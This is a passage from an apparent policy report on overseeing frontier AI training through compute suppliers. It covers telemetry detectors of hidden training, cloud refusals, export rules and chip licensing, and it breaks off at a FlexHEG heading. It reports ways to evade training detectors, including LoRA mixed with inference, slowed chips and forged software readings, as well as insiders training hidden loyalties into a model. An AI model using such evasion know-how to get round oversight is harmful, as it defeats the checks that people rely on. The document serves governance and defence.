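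Inference only runs data forward through the model. In training, the chips also work backwards through it to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and then update the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. During the update, the chips spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory, so their power draw briefly dips. A detector can learn to recognise these patterns.

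Earlier classifiers had reached about 95% accuracy, but mostly on workloads that the researchers ran themselves on a few types of hardware. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate could be too high if an operator had to report every alarm to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran the more extensive of that year's two main tests in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine basic readings from Nvidia chips once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their detector distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy, missing about 1% of training runs and wrongly flagging about 3% of the other workloads.

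That 3% matters if secret training is rare. Suppose an operator tests 1,000 clusters whose users all claim not to be training, and ten of those users are lying. The detector would catch nearly all ten but would also flag about 30 honest customers, so three out of four alarms would be false. Repeated measurements would remove some of the false alarms, but not those caused by harmless workloads that always look like training. An alarm is therefore weak grounds for shutting down a cluster, though it does justify questioning the customer.

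Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own detector. Over five rounds they developed 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chips down or mixing training with inference, and tested the detector on each family without training it on that family. Its accuracy averaged 92.2%, or 95.2% excluding disguises made by someone who had studied the detector. Five families evaded it more than 10% of the time, and its accuracy against the most effective one was about 43%.

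These readings come from software, so a customer who controls the machine could forge them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

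The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested a detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. For three of the disguises, it caught at least 99% of the recordings. The hardest disguise to detect mixed inference with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The detector caught between 48% and 88% of those recordings, depending on the model, and at least 98% once the researchers added a rule for detecting the dip in power.

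The disguises reduce training speed by 28% to 69%. With the same penalties, the 145-day run would take between 202 and 472 days. That delay would be painful for a lab in a race, but a small group that already had a large lead might accept it. LoRA is no use for pretraining a frontier model, but it might be enough to change the loyalties of a finished one, which would take far fewer chips and might fall below a compute threshold.

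Rahman and Tajdari tested machines with up to eight chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one, far fewer than a frontier cluster has. A run on 100,000 chips should be easier to recognise in some ways, because the chips constantly exchange data in regular patterns. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of the training they spread over several chips. But a lab that rents a huge fleet for both training and inference could hide training among its ordinary traffic. Researchers are starting to work on this problem, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a set of power recordings in which training episodes are hidden inside declared inference.

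### A large run with an unknown purpose

Even with a perfect detector, Amazon would learn only that Anthropic is training a model, which is what Anthropic rents the machines for. The power draw and network traffic depend on the size of the model and how the lab has divided the work among the chips, not on what the training text means. A lab could replace a million ordinary documents with a million that teach the model to favour the lab's chief executive, and the chips would perform the same operations in the same order.

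To judge a training run's purpose, somebody would need to know where the data came from, which behaviour the graders reward during reinforcement learning, and who will be able to use the model afterwards. A lab could show all this to an independent auditor, who would tell the cloud operator only whether the run passed.

The operator would still need to know that the lab was following the plan the auditor saw. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that lets a customer prove certain facts about its work while keeping the rest secret. In principle, the auditor could record a digital fingerprint of the approved code and data, and the operator could use the chips to check that the lab's code and data match it. Heim and colleagues considered this promising but noted that nobody had fully validated such methods in real data centres.

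Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the model produces much of its own training material during the run. The auditor would have to approve the tasks and graders in advance instead of a fixed dataset. A skilled insider might also use harmless-looking material to train a hidden loyalty into the model, so a matching fingerprint would prove that the auditor had seen the plan but not that the plan was safe.

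With this arrangement, the operator would only have to check for the auditor's approval and refuse to run anything without it. This is much more realistic for a cloud company than judging what a model is for.

### The contractual right to refuse

Standard cloud contracts can give the operator the right to suspend a customer immediately. The customer agreement that Amazon Web Services (AWS) used in early 2021 allowed it to do so on notice if the customer broke the agreement or its activity posed a security risk. The customer still owed fees during the suspension.

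A cloud operator would have difficulty finding a breach of its acceptable-use policy. These policies typically prohibit activities such as hacking, fraud and hosting illegal content. Training a very large model breaks none of these rules, and neither does training one that favours its owner, unless the plan is itself illegal. An operator that suspected a customer of planning a coup would have to prove it from power readings and invoices.

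Operators could improve their terms of service by adding conditions on AI development, as Heim and colleagues suggest. A useful condition would require the lab to produce an auditor's approval for every run above a certain size, because an operator can easily prove that an approval is missing but could rarely prove a bad motive.

However, frontier labs negotiate their own contracts instead of signing the standard terms, and companies usually publish those contracts only in part, if at all. A lab about to spend tens of billions of dollars has strong reason to resist a clause that lets the supplier stop its work overnight. Operators also have little reason to insist on one, since the lab could take its business to a competitor that didn't.

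### What refusing would cost

A cloud operator can depend heavily on a few customers. CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, reported in its March 2025 prospectus that Microsoft accounted for 62% of its 2024 revenue. Committed contracts brought in 96% of the total, and most were "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. By September 2025, CoreWeave had also signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with OpenAI.

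Take-or-pay terms protect an operator if a customer walks away, but offer little protection if the operator withholds the machines. If CoreWeave suspended OpenAI for a proven breach, it might be able to keep charging. If a court later found no breach, CoreWeave would probably lose the payments and could also owe damages for the delay. The operator would have to take this risk at the start, when it knows least about the run.

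Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4 works out to about $2 per chip-hour. At that price, an operator that suspended 100,000 chips without being paid for them would lose $4.8 million a day, or $144 million over a 30-day investigation. Amazon could absorb that loss without much trouble, but it would be much more serious for CoreWeave, which has heavy debts. Both would also risk losing the customer permanently, which would cost them far more than the suspension itself.

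A rule that shielded operators from damages when they refuse in good faith would remove part of this risk, though they could still lose the customer. American banks have a similar protection when they report suspicious customers.

### Amazon and Parler

Cloud operators sometimes cut customers off. On 9 January 2021, three days after a mob stormed the US Capitol, AWS told the social network Parler that it would suspend its account the following night. AWS said Parler had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence, and that AWS had been sending it examples since November. Parler went offline early on 11 January.

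Parler sued the same day. It argued that AWS owed it 30 days' notice, and that AWS's real motives were political hostility and a wish to help Twitter, another AWS customer. On 21 January a federal judge declined to order AWS to restore the service. She found that the contract allowed AWS to suspend or terminate immediately because of the breach, and that Parler had offered hardly any evidence of a plot with Twitter.

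Parler returned on 15 February with a new host, after 35 days offline. It needed only ordinary servers, which many companies rent out, but these were hard to get at a time when Apple and Google had removed its app and other suppliers had dropped it too. After a public shock, suppliers can all refuse at about the same time without a common rule, but a secret training run would give them no such prompt.

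### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In the second case the operator took much longer. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. The system had been running since 2022. In May, Microsoft had said that a review found no evidence that the Israeli military was using its technology to harm people in Gaza.

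Nine days after the article, Microsoft announced a new review with an outside law firm. On 25 September, the company said it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services because its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. That was 50 days after the article and about three years after the system started. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military.

Microsoft said that it had not read the customer's data during the review. It relied on its own business records, including how much storage the Israeli defence ministry had used in the Netherlands. Those records supported parts of the reporting, but Microsoft had held them before the story came out and they had not caused alarm. Journalists with sources inside Microsoft and the Israeli military revealed what the storage was for. For a training run, the equivalent source would be a whistleblower at the lab.

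The delay also gave the customer time to leave. The Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that it planned to transfer them to AWS. A lab under suspicion could copy its checkpoints just as quickly, but finding another 100,000 chips would be harder. If an operator took 50 days to reach a decision on a 145-day run, the lab would leave with about a third of the training done.

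No law required Amazon or Microsoft to refuse. Both chose to enforce their own terms, under heavy public pressure.

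## Has any law made compute suppliers gatekeepers?

Since 19 November 2026, American export law has made data centres and chip suppliers gatekeepers for Chinese customers. A data centre abroad needs a US government licence to rent large amounts of American computing power to a Chinese company, and chip suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are before shipping to it. The rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so it gives nobody a say over what an American lab trains. A 2024 Californian bill would have required operators of large clusters to be able to shut down a customer's training run, including an American lab's, but the governor vetoed it.

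### California's shutdown switch

The California legislature passed the bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Most of it concerned the developers of very large models, but one section applied to anyone who operated a computing cluster. The bill defined a cluster as machines joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a combined peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that peak takes 100,000 H100s at the speed used in the worked example, or about half as many if one counts 8-bit operations, which are less precise but run twice as fast.

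The duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which at first meant one that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million. The operator would have had to:

1. Record who the customer was, how it paid, how to contact it and what business purpose it had.
2. Assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model.
3. Check all this again before each later use on the same scale.
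4. Log the internet addresses from which the customer used the machines, and when.
5. Keep records of its compliance for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request.
6. Be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

The last duty would have given operators the technical means for an outside veto, but the bill didn't specify when they should use the switch. A cloud company could have complied by installing it and never using it, and wouldn't have had to turn away a customer whose purpose looked bad.

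The penalties were also small. Fines on an operator started at up to $50,000 and could not exceed $10 million for a series of related violations. An operator that suspends 100,000 chips without pay loses about $4.8 million a day, so the maximum fine equaled about two days of revenue. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, which would probably have worried a cloud company more.

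The bill's duties for compute suppliers concerned their customers, so a lab with its own cluster would have had no supplier to check it. The bill also required the developer of a covered model to be able to shut it down, but that would have left control with the developer, whom an outside veto is supposed to restrain.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP but dropped its section on cluster operators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also places its duties on developers. Neither state requires a cloud company to be able to stop a training run.

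### Reports to Washington

California had taken its definition of a cluster almost word for word from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Besides its rules on foreign customers, that order required companies to report the location and computing power of their large clusters, and labs to report their plans for very large training runs. The government would have learned about such a run at an American lab, but the order gave it no power to block one.

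The proposed rules for foreign customers came closer to giving suppliers the power to refuse. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024) presents an analysis of the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal by Tim Fist, a researcher at a Washington think tank. American cloud operators would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and make foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report, within 15 days, any foreign customer's training run that could produce a large model useful for malicious hacking.

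Under the proposal's "special measures", the department could also order operators to cut off a foreign customer with a pattern of using American cloud services for hacking, or everyone in a country where many people did so. The operators would have had 180 days to comply, so a customer could have started the 145-day run from the worked example on the day of the order and finished it five weeks before the deadline.

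Fist liked the general approach but saw that a determined customer might defeat it with shell companies and false papers, which anyone who can pay for a frontier training run can also afford. He also thought cloud operators needed a clearer definition of the runs they had to report, since the draft mentioned little more than "tens of billions" of parameters. The department had not finished the rule when Trump rescinded the order.

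### Renting what they could not buy

The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, extended the restrictions to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it.

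Many companies concluded that US export rules didn't cover selling computing capacity. BIS had long advised that they didn't, because the seller sent the customer no goods, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there rented the chips to Chinese firms.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide chip licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, BIS warned in guidance that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a cloud operator would use its chips to train models for a Chinese company and that the models were meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

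This guidance took a model's purpose into account. But a supplier rarely knows that purpose, and a Chinese company training a model for spies would be unlikely to tell its supplier. The rule that followed 18 months later drops purpose almost entirely and uses facts that a supplier can check more easily.

### How the November 2026 rule works

The new rule is an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect before the public had commented on it. Its text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls AI "super intelligence" throughout, because a recent executive order replaced the term. The central provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence under it when these conditions are met:

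1. It exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip, or a server containing one, to or within a foreign country.
2. The chip is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, computing power to a company with its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a count of 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of these places, so ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, cannot avoid the rule by renting through a company in Singapore.
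3. These customers have access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", a measure of computing speed.
4. The company making the shipment or transfer knows all this. Knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out.

BIS decides on each application case by case. The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, including those in allied countries and those operated by American companies. Because it controls exports and transfers abroad, it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, although the 2024 proposal would have covered one.

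Suppliers can't get around the fourth condition by asking no questions, because BIS requires them to find out how a data centre screens its customers and whether Chinese companies own or control any of those customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must presume that it needs a licence until it resolves the doubt. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that the checks may have to extend to the customer's own customers. The rule also covers a firm that rents the machines and then trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

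The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia imports 1,000 chips for an Australian bank and later rents them to ByteDance. The chips have not moved and still belong to the same operator, but BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Malaysia, which needs a licence. When a supplier makes a delivery that needs no licence, it has to warn the data centre about this rule.

The one exception for customers lets a data centre serve Chinese companies without a licence if they use the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people. The company relying on the exception must report the arrangement, and systems that generate new content don't qualify.

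BIS also added two controls that do not depend on who rents the machines. The first requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned, in which case the supplier must send BIS a monthly report. The second requires chip manufacturers such as TSMC to presume that an advanced chip is meant for an AI data centre unless its designer can show otherwise. According to the National Law Review (2026), BIS has removed some of the ways to show this for designers with a location or parent company in China, the five countries above and certain others.

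### What 12 million units can train

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If the chip handles several lengths at different speeds, the highest result counts. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or twice as many 8-bit operations, so its TPP is about 16,000 either way.

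To find the aggregate, one adds up the TPP of all the chips. Twelve million divided by 16,000 is 750, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Such a group of chips would need a very long time for the training run in the worked example:

5×10^26 FLOP ÷ (750 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4) = 1.67×10^9 seconds, or about 53 years.

A Chinese company that stays below the threshold therefore can't train a model like Grok 4 in any useful time, but it can train a respectable one. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections to other chips. That would take about 155 days on 750 H800s. DeepSeek used 2,048, which would be well over the new limit.

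The threshold measures the computing speed available to a customer, not the total computation the customer performs. It is easier to apply than a limit in FLOP because the operator knows before the customer starts how many chips it has rented out. It also means that a supplier renting 800 chips to a customer needs a licence even if the customer only runs finished models on them.

Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't avoid the licence requirement if the buildings are "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work as one system. The rule adds their chips together, so three linked sites with 300 chips each would have an aggregate TPP of 14.4 million and need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the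 rest, to avoid counting more than they need to.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find that the rule is unclear about whether to add up the computing power rented by different Chinese customers in the same data centre. If two unrelated companies rent 400 chips each, neither reaches the threshold alone, but their combined 12.8 million TPP does, so a cautious operator will add them up.

### A test of headquarters

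If OpenAI rented 100,000 H100s in a Norwegian data centre to train its next model, and ByteDance rented 800 in the next hall, the operator would need an American licence because of ByteDance, which would have less than a hundredth of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI's share would be 133 times the threshold, but section 744.24 would not apply to its training run because OpenAI is an American company. OpenAI could train a model to be secretly loyal to its chief executive without the operator breaking the rule.

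An American lab could get into trouble over its customers, for instance if it used machines abroad to provide models to a Chinese company. Even then, BIS would look at who received the model, and nobody would have to ask whether the lab's board had approved the training run or what was in the data.

The rule therefore fails the first test for a gatekeeper against insiders, because it does not make suppliers collect evidence about the purpose of a run. It is more useful as a model for the other parts of such a safeguard. It gives suppliers a legal duty to ask questions, counts a refusal to answer against the customer, and binds every supplier of covered American technology, which makes it harder for customers to shop around. A law that made suppliers ask whether an independent auditor had approved the run, instead of where the customer's parent company is based, could use much of the same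 procedure. It would need a different legal basis within the United States, where no chip crosses a border.

### The 90-day deadline

Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Having applied by that date is not enough.

The 90-day deadline, like SpaceX's 90-day notice period for Anthropic, leaves time for most of a 145-day training run, and it does not prevent the customer from leaving with its checkpoints. BIS presumably chose 90 days to let businesses sort out their contracts, but a transition period of ordinary length is poorly suited to stopping a run that takes only a few months.

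The sanction for missing the deadline is also indirect. Under the rule, these data centres will "face future export restrictions", so the immediate threat is that they won't be able to buy more American chips, though the installed ones will keep running. This is a serious threat to a data centre that wants to grow, but much less of one if it already has all the chips it needs for a single training run. However, BIS may also try to penalise the operator for an unlicensed transfer.

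The rule also doesn't specify exactly which data centres must meet the deadline. The deadline applies to those that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, a phrase that BIS never defines for this purpose. The obvious reading is the threshold of 12 million TPP, which BIS probably had in mind, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

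### Can BIS regulate a rental?

Export law was written for things that cross borders, and it is doubtful whether BIS can use it to control a service. The bureau calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", but WilmerHale considers it a significant change of policy, because earlier advice said that selling computing capacity was outside the regulations. WilmerHale also notes that BIS had supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over remote access. That support suggests BIS did not already have the power.

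BIS can argue that renting a chip to a new customer counts as a transfer. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, defines a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user. If a data centre stops renting a chip to an Australian bank and starts renting it to ByteDance, both have arguably changed, even though the chip is in the same rack. The obvious reply is that the data centre is still the user and still uses the chip to sell computing time.

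The bureau's case seems stronger for chips that have not yet been shipped. Governments routinely refuse to export a product because of what the buyer will do with it, and a buyer of chips might rent them to a Chinese lab. The case seems weaker for chips that a foreign company lawfully bought years ago and now wants to rent to a new customer. Stopping a training run on an existing cluster depends on control over chips already sold.

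BIS has also claimed that many of the old rentals were already illegal. In its view, the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule covered chips in any data centre where more than half of the total computing power went to a Chinese company. It suggests that companies that broke this requirement should report themselves. Morrison Foerster call the bureau's claims about past deals "contestable", and a National Law Review article mocks the idea of a prohibition that nobody had noticed for three years.

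A court may take a while to settle any of this. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency's rules, so a company might be unable to get a full hearing until BIS penalises it.

The rule's origin is also unusual. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS issues the licences, but another office may decide how strict to be.

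The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt about the Commerce Department's authority. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law when WilmerHale reviewed the rule in mid-November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Under the bill, the department would decide when to restrict remote access, and cloud operators would carry out its decisions. But the bill is aimed at foreign adversaries, so it would not let the department stop a training run at Anthropic or OpenAI.

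### The first refusals

Nvidia reacted to the rule within days. It told the companies that build its chips into servers, including Dell and Supermicro, to stop deliveries to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story carried by CNA. The three people did not know whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia declined to comment.

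This was expensive for Nvidia. It booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, though some of that came from sales to Taiwan and China. A cloud operator that voluntarily refuses a customer risks losing the business to a competitor, but a legal duty that also covers Nvidia's American competitors makes refusal much less costly. Nvidia had been much more lenient when it set its own terms. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that earlier in November Nvidia had told data centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from outside China. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, that would leave about 49,000 chips for Chinese customers, compared with the new threshold of 750.

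The halt also affected companies that had done nothing wrong. A licence requirement works as a ban when the licensing office isn't ready. A Malaysian data centre with no Chinese customers now needs a licence for new chips, and in late November nobody seemed to know how to get one. "There's this new rule but no guidance on execution," a cloud executive told the Financial Times.

The rule has already affected at least one large rental contract. Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, had planned to lease advanced chips to ByteDance. After the halt, some bankers who had agreed to finance the project stopped issuing about $500 million in credit, and ByteDance was considering whether to drop the deal. Banks can evidently act as gatekeepers too, since few companies can build a large cluster without borrowing. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns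 that the rule may affect anyone who finances a foreign data centre.

All of these refusals concern future machines. There are no reports yet of a data centre switching off a Chinese customer's running job because of the rule, and there may be none before the February deadline. So far the rule has shown that a government can get chip makers to stop deliveries quickly, but whether it can get a foreign cloud operator to interrupt a training run is still untested.

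The US government can also relax these restrictions. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to China under licence. The White House collects a 25% fee on each chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. Licensing can therefore become a source of revenue, which makes decisions about who gets chips partly financial.

### Rules that leave the supplier out

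Other recent measures apply to the frontier labs but give compute suppliers no role in overseeing them. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The auditor could supply the evidence about a run's purpose that a cloud operator lacks, but it works under an agreement with the lab, and the accord can't be enforced in court. Nvidia also signed, but it accepted controls on its own work and did not agree to police its customers.

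The European Union's AI Act is binding and uses a compute threshold. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has taken, or will take, more than 10^25 FLOP to train. According to the act's preamble, labs can know this before training ends because they have to book the machines in advance. The company must then test the model, reduce serious risks and protect the model from theft. If it doesn't, the Commission can fine it and have the model restricted or withdrawn from the European market.

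That makes the Commission a gatekeeper for the sale of a model, not for its training. A group that wanted a model for its own secret use would lose little by being unable to sell it in Europe. The act also gives the cloud operator no part in the process. Unlike the compute provider in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's scheme, the operator doesn't have to check for a notification, so a lab that never sent one could still rent 100,000 chips and start training.

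## How would a chip refuse to run without a licence?

A licensed chip would check for a digitally signed permission before doing any work, and would stop or slow down when the permission ran out. Whoever signs the permissions could then halt a training run even on a cluster that the lab owns. But the simplest version can't distinguish a training run from any other job, so the signer couldn't stop training without stopping everything else on the chip. A more ambitious proposal, FlexHEG, would put a second processor next to the chip to check what the chip is computing.

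### What the chip needs

The simple version is called offline licensing. The chip works at full speed only while it has a valid licence, but it doesn't need a constant network connection, so a lab could use it in a data centre cut off from the internet. Some hardware already works similarly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites Intel On Demand, under which customers buy a licence to unlock certain chip functions.

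*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early proposal from the Washington think tank CNAS, would put a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it, was genuine and up to date. It would also check for an operating licence where the rules required one.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version that a chip maker could add to existing chips with a firmware update. It relies on four things inside the chip:

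1. **An identity.** Each chip has a unique number that its owner can read but not change. It also has a secret key, with which it can sign statements about its own state (attestations). The manufacturer keeps the matching public key, so outsiders can check that a statement came from that chip.
2. **Locked firmware.** When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware. A counter that can only go up stops the owner from loading an older version, signed before the licence check existed.
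3. **The keyholder's public key.** The keyholder is the party that signs licences, using a private key. The public key in the firmware can verify those signatures but can't produce them, so an owner who read it still couldn't forge a licence.
4. **Protected memory.** The chip records which licences it has used in a place the owner can't rewrite.

Nvidia's documents suggest that the H100 already has the locked firmware and the version counter. Petrie infers that it must also have some protected memory, though little of it may be free. How well these features would resist tampering by an owner with tools and money is a separate question.

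### From application to shutdown

Petrie's licence is a small signed file. It contains a chip's identity number, a number for the licence itself and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. His example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days. The procedure goes like this:

1. The owner sends the keyholder the identity numbers of its chips. Petrie thinks email would do at first.
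2. The keyholder signs a licence for each chip and sends the files back.
3. When a chip starts, it checks its firmware and then looks for a licence. The signature must be genuine, the identity number must match, and the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before.
4. The chip records the licence number in its protected memory and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs.
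6. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another unused licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

Most of these checks block an obvious way to cheat. Naming a chip in each licence stops a lab from copying one licence to 100,000 machines, and the chip's record stops the lab from loading the same licence again and again. A lab might also save up licences in case the keyholder later refuses to issue more, so Petrie suggests that the keyholder should demand an attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences before issuing a new one.

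Petrie proposes counting cycles because every AI chip can do it and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been in use. A licence could have an expiry date instead, but the chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't set back.

The complete halt in the last step is also a design choice. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes a milder version in which the chip keeps working at reduced capacity, for instance with a limit on how much data it can move to and from memory. If a licence lapsed on day 30 of the 145-day run in the worked example and the chips dropped to a tenth of their speed, the remaining 115 days of work would take 1,150 days. The lab could still recover its files and serve some customers slowly, so a refusal would do less damage to people who had nothing to do with the run.

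### A veto that comes round every month

Suppose each licence allows about 30 days of use, or 3.9×10^15 cycles at the same clock speed. Over that time, the cluster in the worked example does:

100,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2.59×10^6 seconds = 1.04×10^26 FLOP.

Each round of licences therefore covers about 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the run. Every chip needs five licences to finish the run, so the lab needs half a million in total. After the first round, the keyholder decides on days 30, 60, 90 and 120 whether to issue more licences. Licensing in rounds is thus the "middle course" between a single veto at the start and an emergency shutdown.

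Later licensing decisions matter less than early ones, because the lab has saved 21% of the training in checkpoints by day 30 and 83% by day 120.

Licences also stop a run more slowly than a cloud operator can. Once a disconnected chip has loaded a licence, the keyholder cannot cancel the licence and must wait for it to expire. The table shows how much of the run a lab could still complete if the keyholder changed its mind just after issuing a licence.

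| Length of licence | Licences per chip for a 145-day run | Training still possible after the change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 21 | 5% |
| 30 days | 5 | 21% |
| 90 days | 2 | 62% |

A 90-day licence is thus no better than the 90-day notice period in SpaceX's contract with Anthropic. A weekly licence is much better, but it makes honest labs depend on an office to renew every licence on time. Renewals that arrived a day late would leave $4.8 million worth of computing idle.

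The chip may also limit the number of licences. Petrie suggests recording them by permanently burning tiny fuses on the chip, and guesses that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each licence used one bit, five years of monthly licences would take 61 bits, and weekly licences would take 261. He therefore recommends a larger allowance for each licence, but issuing fewer licences means fewer chances to refuse one.

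A chip in Petrie's design also loses the rest of its allowance when it loses power. Machines in a big cluster fail and restart all the time, so a lab would want spare licences, and Petrie would ideally let chips store several. But spares would weaken the veto, because a lab with one spare 30-day licence for every chip could keep training for up to 60 days after the keyholder stopped issuing licences, long enough to complete 41% of the run.

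### Why a licence can't pick out the forbidden run

Petrie's licence doesn't describe a model, a dataset or a purpose. A chip uses up the same allowance whether it trains a secret model, answers customers' questions or predicts the weather. Petrie deliberately kept the licence this simple, and he expects it to be easier to build than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because those had to detect a particular kind of work.

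Suppose Anthropic held licences for all the compute it was using at the end of 2025. The run in the worked example would take up about 8% of that compute. The company's leaders could start the run with licences they had obtained for serving customers, and the keyholder's records would look the same as they did the month before.

Licensing fewer chips wouldn't solve this. To keep Anthropic from putting 100,000 chips on the run, the keyholder would have to license fewer than that in total, which would take away more than nine tenths of the lab's compute. The keyholder could ask on the application form what the chips are for, as Petrie suggests it might, but the chip couldn't check the answer.

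It might help to meter something other than clock cycles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* lists several candidates, including arithmetic operations, energy and the amount of data sent between chips. A large training run needs heavy traffic between chips, so a licence could ration only that traffic. But labs also spread large models over several chips for inference, so serving customers would use up the same ration.

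Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest making licence renewal depend on evidence of how a lab has used its chips. The lab would run software that produces a credible record of this use, and would get its next licences only after auditors had received proof that the use met the agreed conditions. The chip would still check only a signature, because the auditors would judge whether the lab had complied.

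This is the most useful form of the plain licence against a lab's own leaders. A keyholder could demand evidence that the board or an independent auditor had approved every large run, and the demand would apply equally to rented machines and to SpaceX's own cluster at Colossus 2. But the lab could train without approval for up to 30 days before its next evidence was due. And if the lab never provided the evidence, the keyholder would have to shut down chips that were also serving customers, which it might be as reluctant to do as Amazon would be to cut off Anthropic.

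### FlexHEG puts an inspector beside the chip

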